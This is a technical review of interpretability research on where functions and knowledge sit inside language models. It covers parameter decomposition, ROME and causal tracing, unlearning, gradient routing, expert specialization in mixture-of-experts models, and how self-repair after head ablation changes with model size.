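SAEs describe a model's activations but not the weights that produce them. Parameter decomposition tries to split the weights into pieces so that the model needs only a few of them for any one input. Unlike singular directions, the pieces need not be at right angles to each other, and there can be more of them than a matrix has dimensions.

Researchers have so far shown this mostly on small models. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the line of work on toy networks, and *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) replaced its method with a more scalable one, also demonstrated on toy networks. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), Christensen and Smith applied it to one layer of GPT-2 small and found pieces for concepts such as golf and basketball. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun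 and colleagues decomposed every weight matrix outside the embeddings of a four-layer language model with only 67 million parameters. The largest model is Qwen3-8B. In *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), Cao, Pruinelli and Thai decomposed one of its matrices, which holds about 0.2% of its parameters. The largest model in which they decomposed all the layers was GPT-2 small.

Bushnaq and colleagues set a strict standard for calling a piece unnecessary. A second network estimates how much each piece matters at each token position. The output must then stay the same when they remove the unimportant pieces, wholly or partly, in any combination, including combinations an optimizer picks to do the most damage. This is close to the harder test a commenter proposed for Drori's pruned circuits, and both tests detect pieces whose effects cancel.

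Bushnaq and colleagues' model had about 10,000 active pieces and needed an average of 205 at any one position. Running it on only the needed pieces raised its prediction loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff. The original model had reached that level after about a tenth of its training, so the 205 pieces leave out a fair amount. The model also met the strict standard only partly. After 20 steps of searching for damaging combinations, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83, and after 160 steps it was 25. A divergence of 25 means that some "unnecessary" pieces can still wreck the output, although Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable.

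Cao and colleagues tie each piece to a feature that a sparse autoencoder learns at the same time, and train the pieces to reproduce the output of their own matrix instead of the whole model's. In Qwen3-8B, they removed the pieces with the strongest estimated effect on a chosen feature. This edit was 6.7 times as specific to that feature as removing random pieces, or 11.1 times when they targeted several features together. The same kind of edit using pieces from Bushnaq and colleagues' method was no more specific than a random edit. However, that comparison comes from the developers of a rival method and covers only one matrix.

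Even for the better edits, the change in the target feature was only about 5% of the change in other features, by Cao and colleagues' measure. The features came from another SAE, so the doubts about SAEs apply here too. The random pieces came from the same decomposition, so the comparison tests whether Cao and colleagues chose the right pieces, but not whether a random decomposition would have contained equally good ones.

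The small-model result most relevant to earlier ablation studies is Bushnaq and colleagues' finding that attention pieces typically span several heads. For example, the pieces that attend to the previous token were spread across heads. Zeroing one head in such a model removes part of many pieces and leaves the rest of each in place. If larger models are built the same way, some of the overlap and partial damage in head-by-head studies may occur because heads are the wrong units to ablate.

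## Finding where knowledge sits in order to edit or remove it

Developers sometimes want to correct one fact in a model, or delete private or dangerous information, without retraining the whole model. An obvious plan is to find the weights that hold the knowledge and change only those. This assumes that the best place to edit knowledge is where it causally affects the model's output.

### Causal tracing and ROME

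Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed the best-known version of this plan. To find a fact, they used causal tracing, which runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researcher saves its internal activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle"), so the probability of "Seattle" drops.
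3. In the restored run, the researcher repeats the corrupted run but puts back the saved vector at one token position in one layer. Later layers then compute as usual.

The tracing effect is the recovery in the right answer's probability:

$$\text{tracing effect}=P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle})-P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream in layer 15 at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

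Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the second weight matrix of an MLP block, *W*, as a memory. The neurons' activations form a key that identifies the subject, and multiplying the key by *W* gives a value that describes it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes the subject's key **k**<sub>∗</sub> and searches for a value **v**<sub>∗</sub> that makes the model answer "Paris". It then replaces *W* with

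$$\hat W=W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}\mathbf k_*)^{\top},\qquad \Lambda=\frac{\mathbf v_*-W\mathbf k_*}{(C^{-1}\mathbf k_*)^{\top}\mathbf k_*}$$

where *C* describes how keys vary across ordinary text. The new matrix turns **k**<sub>∗</sub> into exactly **v**<sub>∗</sub>, and it changes other subjects' values less if their keys are dissimilar. For example, if *C* is the identity matrix and **k**<sub>∗</sub> is (1, 0), a subject with the key (0.1, 1) gets a tenth of the change. The edit is "rank-one" because two vectors describe it completely, but it can alter every weight in the matrix.

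Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false facts. The edited models gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one on essentially all the original prompts and on 96.4% of paraphrases. On prompts about similar subjects, the right answer was still more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Edits to the middle layers, where the average tracing effects were also high, generalized best. Each edit works in only one direction. A model edited to answer that the Space Needle is in Paris needs a second edit to change its answer about Seattle's landmark.

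### Why tracing doesn't find the best layer to edit

Meng and colleagues compared averages over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether tracing also predicts where to edit an individual fact. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and used ROME to edit each fact in nine layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success. Adding each fact's tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

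ROME succeeded at almost every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tested other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left much more for tracing to explain. Adding tracing still raised that figure by at most 3.2 percentage points.

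Both studies can be right, because middle layers can be good places to edit on average even if a strong trace at layer 17 for a particular fact is no reason to edit that fact there. Tracing finds where information about the subject passes through the model during recall. An edit only has to add a signal strong enough for later layers to use, and this signal can override what the other layers contribute. Hase and colleagues suggest that "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They find this somewhat puzzling, because later layers normally depend on the right input from earlier ones.

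### Knowledge neurons

Dai and colleagues had claimed more specifically in 2022 that individual MLP neurons store facts, such as Ottawa being the capital of Canada. They selected these "knowledge neurons" with a gradient-based attribution method and edited facts in BERT by changing the corresponding rows of an MLP matrix.

*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) calls the claim that neurons store facts ambitious. Earlier work had linked neurons to shallow patterns, such as periods of time that end in the letter "a". A neuron can respond to a pattern and make "Ottawa" more likely without storing the fact that Ottawa is the capital of Canada.

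The selected neurons are also neither very stable nor very specific. Yuheng Chen and colleagues found that paraphrases of the same question can yield different neurons. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2024) found that attribution mostly selects the same neurons for different memorized texts, according to *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026).

Editing these neurons did not work well in GPT-2 XL. In Meng and colleagues' comparison, it raised the share of prompts on which the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one from 22.2% to only 28.7%. This is weaker evidence than the instability of the selections, because Meng and colleagues developed a rival method and Dai and colleagues had worked with a different type of model.

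### Whether knowing the location helps unlearning

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses specified knowledge and keeps the rest. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested whether localization helps, using questions about invented authors and two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used each of three localization methods to select 10% of a model's value vectors, the weights through which individual neurons write to the residual stream. They then ran the same unlearning procedure on each selection and on a random 10%, and scored the trade-off between forgetting and retention, with higher scores being better. Random vectors scored higher than all three methods in both models (0.529 versus 0.491 to 0.525 in Llama, and 0.582 versus 0.508 to 0.542 in OLMo).

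The methods might have selected the wrong vectors, so Lee and colleagues created a case where they knew which vectors held the knowledge. They first trained a model on the authors it should remember. They then taught it the other authors while updating only a random 10% of value vectors, so everything it learned about those authors came from changes to these vectors. Finally, they tried to remove that knowledge by updating either the same vectors or a different random 10%.

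Even perfect localization made no clear difference. Across four unlearning methods and two models, targeting the true location gave the better trade-off score in four of eight comparisons, and average scores never differed by more than 0.007. Each comparison used only five random seeds, so a small benefit is still possible. But unlearning evidently doesn't have to reverse the weight changes that stored the knowledge, because changes elsewhere can have much the same effect on the output.

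Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, however, present evidence that locating knowledge can help remove it more durably. They used a probe to find the layers where an athlete's sport becomes readable from the model's activations, then trained only the MLP blocks in those layers to give a wrong sport. For comparison, they trained components chosen by causal tracing. They then retrained each edited model on the right answers for half of the athletes and tested it on the other half. As much as 63% of the forgotten information came back after the edits based on causal tracing, compared with about 20% after the edits to the layers found with the probe.

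Probes could also still recover the original sport almost perfectly from the early layers of models edited with causal tracing. As a control, Guo and colleagues included random components with the same number of parameters, and report that their conclusions held. But the relearning result comes from a single task. On their other tasks, relearning was either too easy or too hard whichever components were chosen.

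The two studies' results may differ because they tested different things. Lee and colleagues mainly measured the model's answers, while Guo and colleagues also tested whether the information behind the answers survived. The location of an edit could matter little for suppressing an answer but more for removing the underlying information. Guo and colleagues also targeted a step the model normally uses in recall, whereas Lee and colleagues' "true location" was a random set of vectors with no special role before training.

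Unlearning may also depend on how much structure the unwanted knowledge shares with other knowledge. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and unlearning algorithms fixed and varied only the model. With all three algorithms, models with more disentangled representations had a better trade-off between forgetting and retention. Further training can also change which components matter, so previously identified locations can become outdated. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) reports that gradient-based methods are better at predicting which components will matter after later updates.

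### Keeping one skill and pruning the rest

In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) tried to keep one skill and prune everything else, the reverse of removing specific knowledge. Their main experiments used small networks and an artificial task based on parity (whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s).

Each input begins with control bits that select which of the remaining bits to check for 1s. Suppose control bits A, B and C select the strings 101, 100 and 111. If only A is on, there are two 1s to count, so the answer is "even". If all three are on, there are six 1s among the nine bits, so the answer is again "even". In that case, a network can find the parity of each string and then combine the three results.

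Networks learned the combined tasks much more easily when they were also trained on the simple ones. In a version with four strings of four bits, 27 of 40 networks learned the combined task this way, compared with none of 40 trained on the combined task alone. A developer who wants a narrow skill may therefore have to train a broader model first and then remove the other skills.

Michaud and colleagues tested pruning on networks trained on two separate families of tasks, ABC and DEF. They removed the neurons that mattered least for the combined ABC task, then briefly retrained the network on that task. The retraining was too short for the network to learn the task from scratch, so any recovered ability must have partly survived the pruning. When they pruned as far as they could without permanently losing ABC, they could often recover some of DEF as well.

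How well the two skills were separated depended on the random seed, so no one could have predicted it from even a complete description of the task and architecture. In some networks, pruning for ABC eliminated DEF, while in others with the same design and training data, the two skills were entangled.

Michaud and colleagues got much cleaner results after further training on ABC with a penalty called the group lasso:

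$$R(\theta)=\sum_{g}\sqrt{\sum_{i\in g}\theta_i^2}$$

Each group *g* contains all the weights into and out of one neuron. Two neurons whose weights each have a total length of 1 add 2 to the penalty, while one neuron of length √2 adds only 1.41, so the penalty favours using fewer neurons. After this training, the researchers could prune more neurons without losing ABC, and they could not recover DEF at any level of pruning. But the training rewarded only ABC, so it both concentrated ABC in fewer neurons and erased DEF. The result therefore doesn't show that a network could keep both skills and store them separately.

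They also tried to extract a Python specialist from Llama-3.2-1B. They pruned MLP neurons and dimensions of the residual stream, then retrained the model on Python code. For a given model size and amount of data, pruning and retraining seemed to work much better than training a small model from scratch. It also beat distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one's predictions.

The advantage probably came from starting with a trained model rather than from locating the Python skill within it. After enough retraining, models with randomly chosen parts removed did about as well as models that had lost the parts with the lowest importance scores for Python. Michaud and colleagues did not test whether the pruned language models had lost their other skills.

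### Training knowledge into chosen weights

Developers can also decide where knowledge will go before the model learns it. In ordinary training, every example can update every weight. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, makes the update depend on the type of data. In its simplest form, the update to weight *i* on example *x* is

$$\theta_i\leftarrow\theta_i-\eta\,m_i(x)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_i}$$

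where η is the learning rate and *L* is the loss. The mask *mᵢ*(*x*) is 1 if this type of example may change the weight and 0 if it may not. If biology texts can update only one group of neurons, a developer can later prune that group to remove biology. Selective gradient masking (2025) also sets selected gradients to zero according to the data. The developer no longer has to search for the knowledge, but does have to label the relevant data before training.

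Boglioni and colleagues used this technique to build models in which they knew where personal information was stored. They divided 1,200 invented people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Texts about a person could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change all of them. One model had 1 billion parameters and the other had 7 billion. With only 1% or 2% of the weights per group, the models failed to memorize enough to be useful.

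They then tried to remove three groups and keep the other three. AlphaEdit is a successor to ROME, MemFlex uses gradients to choose which parts of the model to update, and SimNPO trains the model against the unwanted answers without choosing a location. OracleGrad is a simple method that they told which weights to change. These are the results for email addresses in the smaller model:

| Method | Unwanted answers: tokens still right | Wanted answers: tokens right | Change in MMLU (points) | Location score |
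|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 58.8% | +0.1 | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8% | 98.0% | −1.5 | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7% | 100.0% | −1.8 | 0.515 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6% | 100.0% | −1.2 | 0.915 |

The location score is an AUC that measures how well signs of targeted change distinguish the right weights from the others, so 0.5 is chance. The test puts AlphaEdit and MemFlex at a disadvantage because they choose whole parts of a model, while the right weights were scattered at random through all the eligible parts. Removing knowledge from known weights also did much less harm to the larger model's MMLU score. OracleGrad never lowered it by more than 1.5 points, while SimNPO lowered it by 25 to 31 points, depending on the type of information.

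To test relearning, Boglioni and colleagues retrained the models on other people's data and prompted them 200 times for each forgotten person. Models treated with OracleGrad leaked the fewest email addresses, but SimNPO protected phone and driver's licence numbers as well as OracleGrad did.

OracleGrad also uses a different training objective from the other methods, and Boglioni and colleagues did not run it on a random set of weights of the same size, so its advantage may come partly from the objective. Lee and colleagues did keep the method fixed and found no benefit from using the true location, but they measured the trade-off between forgetting and retention, not resistance to relearning.

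Developers can build localization into a model through masked training, which confines what the model learns from certain texts to certain weights. Ordinary training has no such restriction, so the success of masking doesn't show that localization arises without it. Boglioni and colleagues found that random individual weights could store the information about as well as randomly chosen whole heads and neurons, so the chosen weights were not especially suited to it. They also caution that ordinary models may not store memories in very localized ways.

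In *Functional Subnetwork Localization for Efficient Continual Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), Jiang, Zhu and colleagues claim to find natural divisions in pretrained models. They sorted instructions into six types of thinking, such as analysis and evaluation, and used gradients to select the most important weights for each type. The sets overlapped by less than 0.002%, and restricting later training to the matching set reduced forgetting of earlier skills. But the gradients came from asking the model to name the type of thinking rather than do it. Jiang and colleagues also warn that the low overlap doesn't prove the sets work independently.

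## Specialization in mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models limit which weights are used to process a text, whereas masked training limits which weights the text can change. Each MoE layer runs only a few of its experts (alternative MLP blocks) on any one token. For example, Cohere's open-weights model Command A+ has 218 billion parameters but uses only 25 billion per token. Experts are obvious candidates for modules because the designers have already divided the network into parts that can run without each other.

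### How routing works

For each token, a small network called the router reads the residual stream **x** and scores every expert. A softmax turns the scores into weights *pᵢ* that add up to 1, and the layer runs only the *k* experts with the largest weights:

$$\mathbf y=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top-}k}p_i(\mathbf x)\,E_i(\mathbf x)$$

Here *Eᵢ*(**x**) is the output of expert *i*. If four experts have weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 and *k* is 2, the output is 0.5*E*₁ + 0.3*E*₂. Some models rescale the chosen weights to add up to 1, which gives 0.625 and 0.375 in this example. Many models also have shared experts that run on every token. In Command A+, the router chooses eight of 128 experts, and one shared expert always runs.

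Training usually adds a penalty for using the experts unevenly:

$$L_{\text{balance}}=n\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_iP_i$$

where *n* is the number of experts, *fᵢ* is the share of tokens that go to expert *i*, and *Pᵢ* is its average weight. With one expert per token, the penalty is 1 if usage is perfectly even and approaches *n* if every token goes to the same expert.

### Why routing frequency isn't enough

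The router may send mathematical text to certain experts because of the words in it, so the experts that run most often on such text may not specialize in mathematics. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the choice of expert often depends on the token itself and not on its context, and that the balancing penalty makes experts somewhat redundant. A chosen expert may also do very little, because its output can be close to zero (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026, *The Expert Strikes Back*).

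Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested whether such records predict what happens when an expert is removed. They used three models with 60 or 64 routed experts per layer. At each of 200 token positions, they ranked the active experts by a summary statistic, such as how often each one runs overall, and compared the damage from zeroing the top-ranked and bottom-ranked experts. None of their four statistics reliably predicted the damage in any of the 15 layers they tested. Even an expert's weight on the specific token predicted it reliably only in the last layer of one model, OLMoE.

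One reason is that removing an expert often makes almost no difference. OLMoE has 16 layers and runs eight experts per token. Engmann and colleagues zeroed its active experts in one layer at one position, starting with those with the largest weights. The table gives the average increase in loss, in nats:

| Experts removed | Layer 0 | Layer 7 | Layer 9 | Layer 15 (last) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.082 |
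| 2 of 8 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.060 | 0.155 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.019 | 0.022 | 0.073 | 0.290 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.028 | 0.020 | 0.083 | 0.431 |

Even in the last layer, the median increase in loss with seven experts removed was below 0.02 nats. The average is high because the loss rose by more than 2.6 nats on about one token in 20.

With seven of the eight experts gone, only the one with the smallest weight is left, so the experts in most of these layers seem nearly dispensable as a group at any single position. This doesn't show that they duplicate each other. Other layers may compensate, as in self-repair. The damage could be much greater if the same experts were missing at every position or in several layers at once.

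### A pre-registered test on Command A+

Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, removed whole groups of experts at every position. They pre-registered the test, which means that they fixed the groups and the criteria for success before seeing the results:

1. They ran labelled texts through Command A+ and recorded how much routing weight each expert received.
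2. For Arabic, Chinese, Spanish, mathematics, code and general reasoning, they chose the 16 experts whose use was most skewed towards that category. They call each group a family.
3. They masked one family at a time by setting its router scores to minus infinity, so that the router chose other experts instead.
4. They measured the damage to each category and compared it with the damage from masking about ten random sets of 16 experts.

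A family counts as a module if it passes two tests. The damage to its own category must exceed the average damage from random sets by more than two standard deviations, and the damage to any other category must be at most a third of the damage to its own. Languages are compared only with other languages, and abilities with other abilities. Salomone and colleagues registered these rules for the raw estimates, but base their main conclusion on a stricter version that uses the unfavourable ends of 95% confidence intervals.

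These are the increases in loss, in nats, with the languages tested on Wikipedia articles:

| Family | Own category | Threshold from random sets | Worst other category | Worst as share of own | Raw rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | 24% | Pass | Pass |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | 33% | Pass | Fail |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | 59% | Fail | Fail |
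| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | 22% | Pass | Fail |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) | 35% | Fail | Fail |
| General reasoning | 0.10 | 0.19 | – | – | Fail | Fail |

Only the Arabic family passes the strict version of the test. Masking it raises the model's perplexity on Arabic about sixfold, and the increase was almost identical (1.81 nats) with full-precision weights. Salomone and colleagues suggest that Arabic separates well because it has its own script and vocabulary. That can't be the whole explanation, because Chinese also has its own script and fails both versions.

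### How the verdicts change

The Spanish, mathematics and code families all damage their own category more than random sets do, but whether they look selective depends on the measure. Salomone and colleagues used four measures: task accuracy, and the likelihood the model assigns to a problem's text, to its correct solution, and to ordinary text in each language.

The result for Spanish depends on the corpus. The family was clearly selective on a set of translated passages. On Wikipedia, it passed the raw rule by 0.002 nats, but in the full-precision model it failed by 0.015 nats.

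Whether the mathematics family counts as selective depends on the metric and the statistical rule. Measured by the likelihood of correct solutions, its worst side effect is a smaller share of its main effect than the Arabic family's is. It fails the strict rule because the effects are small and the estimates uncertain, so the failure is more a lack of evidence for selectivity than evidence against it. Measured by accuracy, the family looks entangled with general reasoning, since masking it lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on a mathematics test and 11 on a general one. But the mathematics sample had only 25 problems, so the 16-point drop amounts to four problems.

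Masking the code family had no measurable effect on the model's accuracy at writing programs, in a sample of 60. But it raised the loss on the text of coding problems by 1.29 nats, the largest such effect for any ability. It also raised the loss on mathematics problems by 0.62 nats. With correct solutions as the measure, it missed the raw rule by only 0.009.

The one-third rule may also be too demanding, because it doesn't subtract the damage that masking any 16 experts would do. Masking the Spanish family raises the loss on Arabic by 0.43 nats, which is below the 0.64 threshold from masking random sets. The mathematics family's effect on general reasoning is also below the random threshold. Some of what looks like shared machinery may therefore be this general damage.

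The families may be poorly chosen. Salomone and colleagues appear to use one list of 16 expert numbers for all 32 layers, since they describe the Spanish and Arabic families as sharing experts 30 and 86. But expert 30 in one layer has no built-in connection to expert 30 in another. Such a list would mix specialized experts with unrelated ones, and choosing experts separately in each layer might reveal more modules.

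The study covers one model, and its accuracy samples are small. As a positive control, Salomone and colleagues applied their method to Qwen3-30B-A3B, in which earlier work had found separate experts for languages and tasks. The overlap between top experts, measured by the Jaccard index, was 0.60 for two languages and 0.19 for a language and a task. A roughly similar comparison in Command A+ gave 0.49 and 0.40. The Qwen3 result shows that their routing analysis can detect separate groups, but it doesn't test the ablation step. They had no negative control, such as a model known to have no modules, so it is unclear how often a family would pass by chance.

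Another of their results is consistent with the redundancy in OLMoE. When they masked up to 32 of the experts most shared across the categories, accuracy on general questions fell by only about 11 points, with no sudden drop. Heavy use of an expert was therefore a poor sign that the model needed it.

### Separate experts for languages and tasks

Bandarkar and colleagues did the earlier work on Qwen3, in a study of four MoE models. They counted an expert as specialized for mathematics or medicine if the share of tokens it was active on was at least 30 percentage points higher in texts on that subject than in general English text. They counted it as multilingual if the same was true of text in any of the non-English languages they studied. No expert in any model met both criteria.

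This lack of overlap is weaker evidence than it sounds, because few experts meet such a high threshold, and small sets chosen at random would rarely overlap anyway. In one experiment with Qwen3, Bandarkar and colleagues selected 22 mathematics experts from the 3,584 in its middle layers. Steering the router towards those experts raised average accuracy on mathematics problems in ten other languages from 76.4% to 78.0%, which is some causal evidence of specialization. The same approach worked in two other models, but only in the middle layers, where routing differs least between languages. Bandarkar and colleagues scored the models only on mathematics and medicine, so they did not show that disabling the task experts would leave language ability intact.

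Categories like "mathematics" may be too broad to describe what experts specialize in. Herbst and colleagues argue that experts specialize in narrow operations, such as closing brackets in LaTeX (a typesetting language) or completing the names of chemicals. They had a language model describe hundreds of experts, based on the texts on which each contributed most. For most experts, a second model could use the description to recognize new examples of such texts well.

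Their evidence that the experts cause the predicted behaviour is weaker. For 30 OLMoE experts, they wrote sentences where the expert's description implied it should promote a particular word, such as "room" in "the elephant in the room". The expert was usually among the top eight in its layer by direct effect on that word. But only eight experts per layer run at a time, so this ranking shows little more than that the router chose the expert. Sorting the vocabulary into 5,000 groups instead of ten also made experts look more specialized. But their measure tends to rise whenever groups get smaller, so the comparison is only weak evidence that experts are narrow specialists.

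### Specialized neurons across experts

Specialization can also cross the boundaries between experts. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, scored individual neurons in six MoE models. The importance of neuron *i* in expert *e* for a set of texts is

$$I_i^e=\sqrt{\sum_t\big[p^e(t)\,a_i^e(t)\big]^2}\;\,\big\|\mathbf w_i^e\big\|$$

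where *pᵉ*(*t*) is the expert's routing weight on token *t* (zero if it doesn't run), *aᵢᵉ*(*t*) is the neuron's activation, and **w***ᵢᵉ* is the vector of weights through which it writes to the residual stream. A neuron scores highly if it writes a lot, in an expert that the router uses heavily.

Zhou and colleagues selected the top 6.25% of neurons for each of nine groups of texts, covering chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code. Two samples from the same group shared 58% to 74% of their neurons, compared with 15% to 24% for samples from different groups. Vocabulary doesn't explain most of this gap, since at least 74% of it remained when they scored neurons only on the few tokens that occur in every group. The format of the text also matters, as neuron sets for written answers and multiple-choice questions on the same subject shared only about 35%.

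The specialized neurons were spread unevenly over experts that also process other subjects. For a given subject, 13% to 23% of experts had an unusually large share of its exclusive neurons, and together they held 66% to 83% of them. The router also tended to favour these experts for that subject. An expert can therefore be partly specialized in code while still processing other subjects, which would help explain why masking whole experts gives such mixed results.

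Zeroing the top 10% of neurons for code reduced scores on the programming test HumanEval from between 37% and 98% to zero in all six models. Zeroing the top 10% for mathematics reduced scores on GSM8K to at most 1.1%. Zeroing a random 10% never lowered a score by more than 16 points on any test. But Zhou and colleagues tested each ablated model only on the matching subject. The sets include neurons that several subjects share, so a model without its code neurons might fail at mathematics too. The result therefore shows that the neurons are necessary for their subject, but not that they are selective for it. Domain-specific neurons also exist in dense models (those without routing).

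### Training experts to specialize

Developers can also train for specialization. In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) copied every layer of a trained model four times, including the attention heads, to make experts for language, logic, social reasoning and world knowledge. A router sends each token to one copy. The researchers first trained the copies on 3,055 examples in which another model had assigned each sentence to an expert, then trained the router on the same examples. Finally, they trained everything together on 939,000 ordinary examples without assignments, and the experts largely kept their specialties.

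Removing the logic expert greatly lowered scores on two mathematics benchmarks, while removing the social expert slightly raised them. But some groups of reasoning tasks depended on several experts, and removing the language expert lowered scores on every benchmark. AlKhamissi and colleagues haven't shown that the method works in models larger than 3 billion parameters. When they copied only the MLP blocks, as in a standard MoE model, the experts did not clearly specialize at some model sizes.

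In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained a model of the same name without assigning subjects. It has 14 billion parameters and 128 experts per layer. During training, the router first picks a pool of experts for each document, using the average routing weights over the document's tokens. Each token can then use only experts from that pool. The pool's size varies randomly between documents so that the model learns to work with different sizes.

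The usual balancing penalty makes it harder for a document to stay within its pool of experts, because developers often calculate the penalty over just a few documents at a time, which pushes each document's tokens towards many experts. Wang and colleagues calculated it over many documents at once, so that different documents use different experts but each document can stay within its pool.

They then tested whether the experts most relevant to a subject were enough on their own by removing the rest. With a quarter of the experts left, EMO lost about 1 percentage point on general-knowledge tests, compared with about 10 for a standard MoE model trained on the same data. With an eighth left, the losses were about 3 and 15 points. A more sophisticated way of choosing experts didn't prevent the standard model's large losses. The standard model's routing mostly grouped tokens by type, such as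 prepositions or names, while EMO's grouped them by topic, such as health or politics.

The full EMO model performed about as well as the standard one on multiple-choice tests but slightly worse on tasks that require written answers (57.9% against 59.7%). Wang and colleagues suggest using its routing to flag odd behaviour, such as creative-writing experts running on a mathematics question. They did not test whether the model loses its ability in a subject when that subject's experts are removed. Even if a quarter of the experts can be enough for mathematics, the other three quarters might be able to do it too.

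## How localization changes with model size

Developers keep replacing their models with larger ones, so a finding about localization is more useful if it also holds at the next size up. Published comparisons disagree about whether larger models are more localized, partly because "more localized" can refer to four quantities that need not move together:

- the number of components a function needs
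- their share of the model's components
- the harm from removing them
- how much of the damage the rest of the model repairs

The share of heads that a function uses is the easiest measure to misread. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 and Llama-3.1-70B has 5,120. If a function used five heads in each model, its share would fall from 3.5% to 0.5% to 0.1%. By that measure, it would be about 36 times as localized in the largest model as in the smallest, although it would still use five heads. If its share stayed the same instead, it would use 178 heads in the largest model, and anyone who had to inspect them would call the function less localized.

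In real results also, the share of a model's parts that are kept can fall with model size while the number kept rises. In the copying circuits that Makou and colleagues extracted, the share of edges kept falls from about 30% in Pythia-70M to about 3% in Pythia-1.4B. The larger model has roughly 60 times as many possible edges, so the number kept rises about sixfold. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) reports that a method for improving CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, switched off 31% of the heads in the smallest version and 40% in the largest. The paper takes this as a sign that larger models have more redundant heads, but the number of heads left on also rises, from about 100 to about 300.

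### Matching the damage

The best-controlled comparison of repair comes from Gupta and colleagues, in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*. They used the task of picking the right name (IOI) and measured the right name's lead over the wrong one in logits. In each model they identified the retrieval heads, which attend to the right name and raise its logit, and zeroed the strongest ones. They then accounted for the result with an identity:

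$$H = D - R - B - N$$

- *D*, the deficit, is the direct contribution to the lead that the damaged heads lose.
- *R*, the release, is how much less the copy-suppression heads (such as head 10.7 in GPT-2 small) subtract from the lead.
- *B*, the backup response, is the net change in the direct contributions of all other heads and MLP blocks.
- *N* is the effect of the final normalization.
- *H*, the harm, is the fall in the lead at the output.

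If nothing responded to the damage, *H* would equal *D*. The identity is true by definition, so the evidence comes from how its terms differ between models.

Gupta and colleagues removed retrieval heads in steps from six Pythia models and interpolated to the point where each model had lost 0.5 logits of the heads' direct contribution. Removing the same number of heads from each model would have been an unfair test, because the top ten contribute about 1.3 logits in one model and 3.7 in another. In the 410-million-parameter model, the rest of the network compensated by about 0.55 logits, so the right name's lead ended slightly above its starting value. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the lead fell by 0.38 logits. Baseline performance can't explain the difference, because all six models preferred the right name on at least 99% of prompts, with average leads of 3.95 to 5.05.

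A second experiment on 2,000 new prompts, with a deficit of about 0.8 logits, gives the full breakdown:

| Model | *D* | *R* | *B* | *N* | *H* | *H* as share of *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.797 | 0.583 | 0.161 | 0.120 | −0.067 | −8% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.795 | −0.045 | 1.021 | 0.045 | −0.226 | −28% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.756 | 0.003 | 0.752 | 0.028 | −0.027 | −4% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.888 | 0.167 | 0.180 | 0.065 | 0.476 | 54% |
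| Pythia-6.9B | 0.829 | 0.106 | 0.153 | 0.009 | 0.561 | 68% |
| Pythia-12B | 0.851 | 0.076 | 0.144 | 0.049 | 0.581 | 68% |

The change with model size looks more abrupt than gradual. The three smaller models compensate for the entire deficit, while more than half of it remains in the three larger ones, and the 6.9B and 12B models hardly differ. Extending the trend to models with hundreds of billions of parameters would be guesswork. "Brittle" is also a strong word for the result, since the 12B model still favours the right name by almost four logits after losing 0.38.

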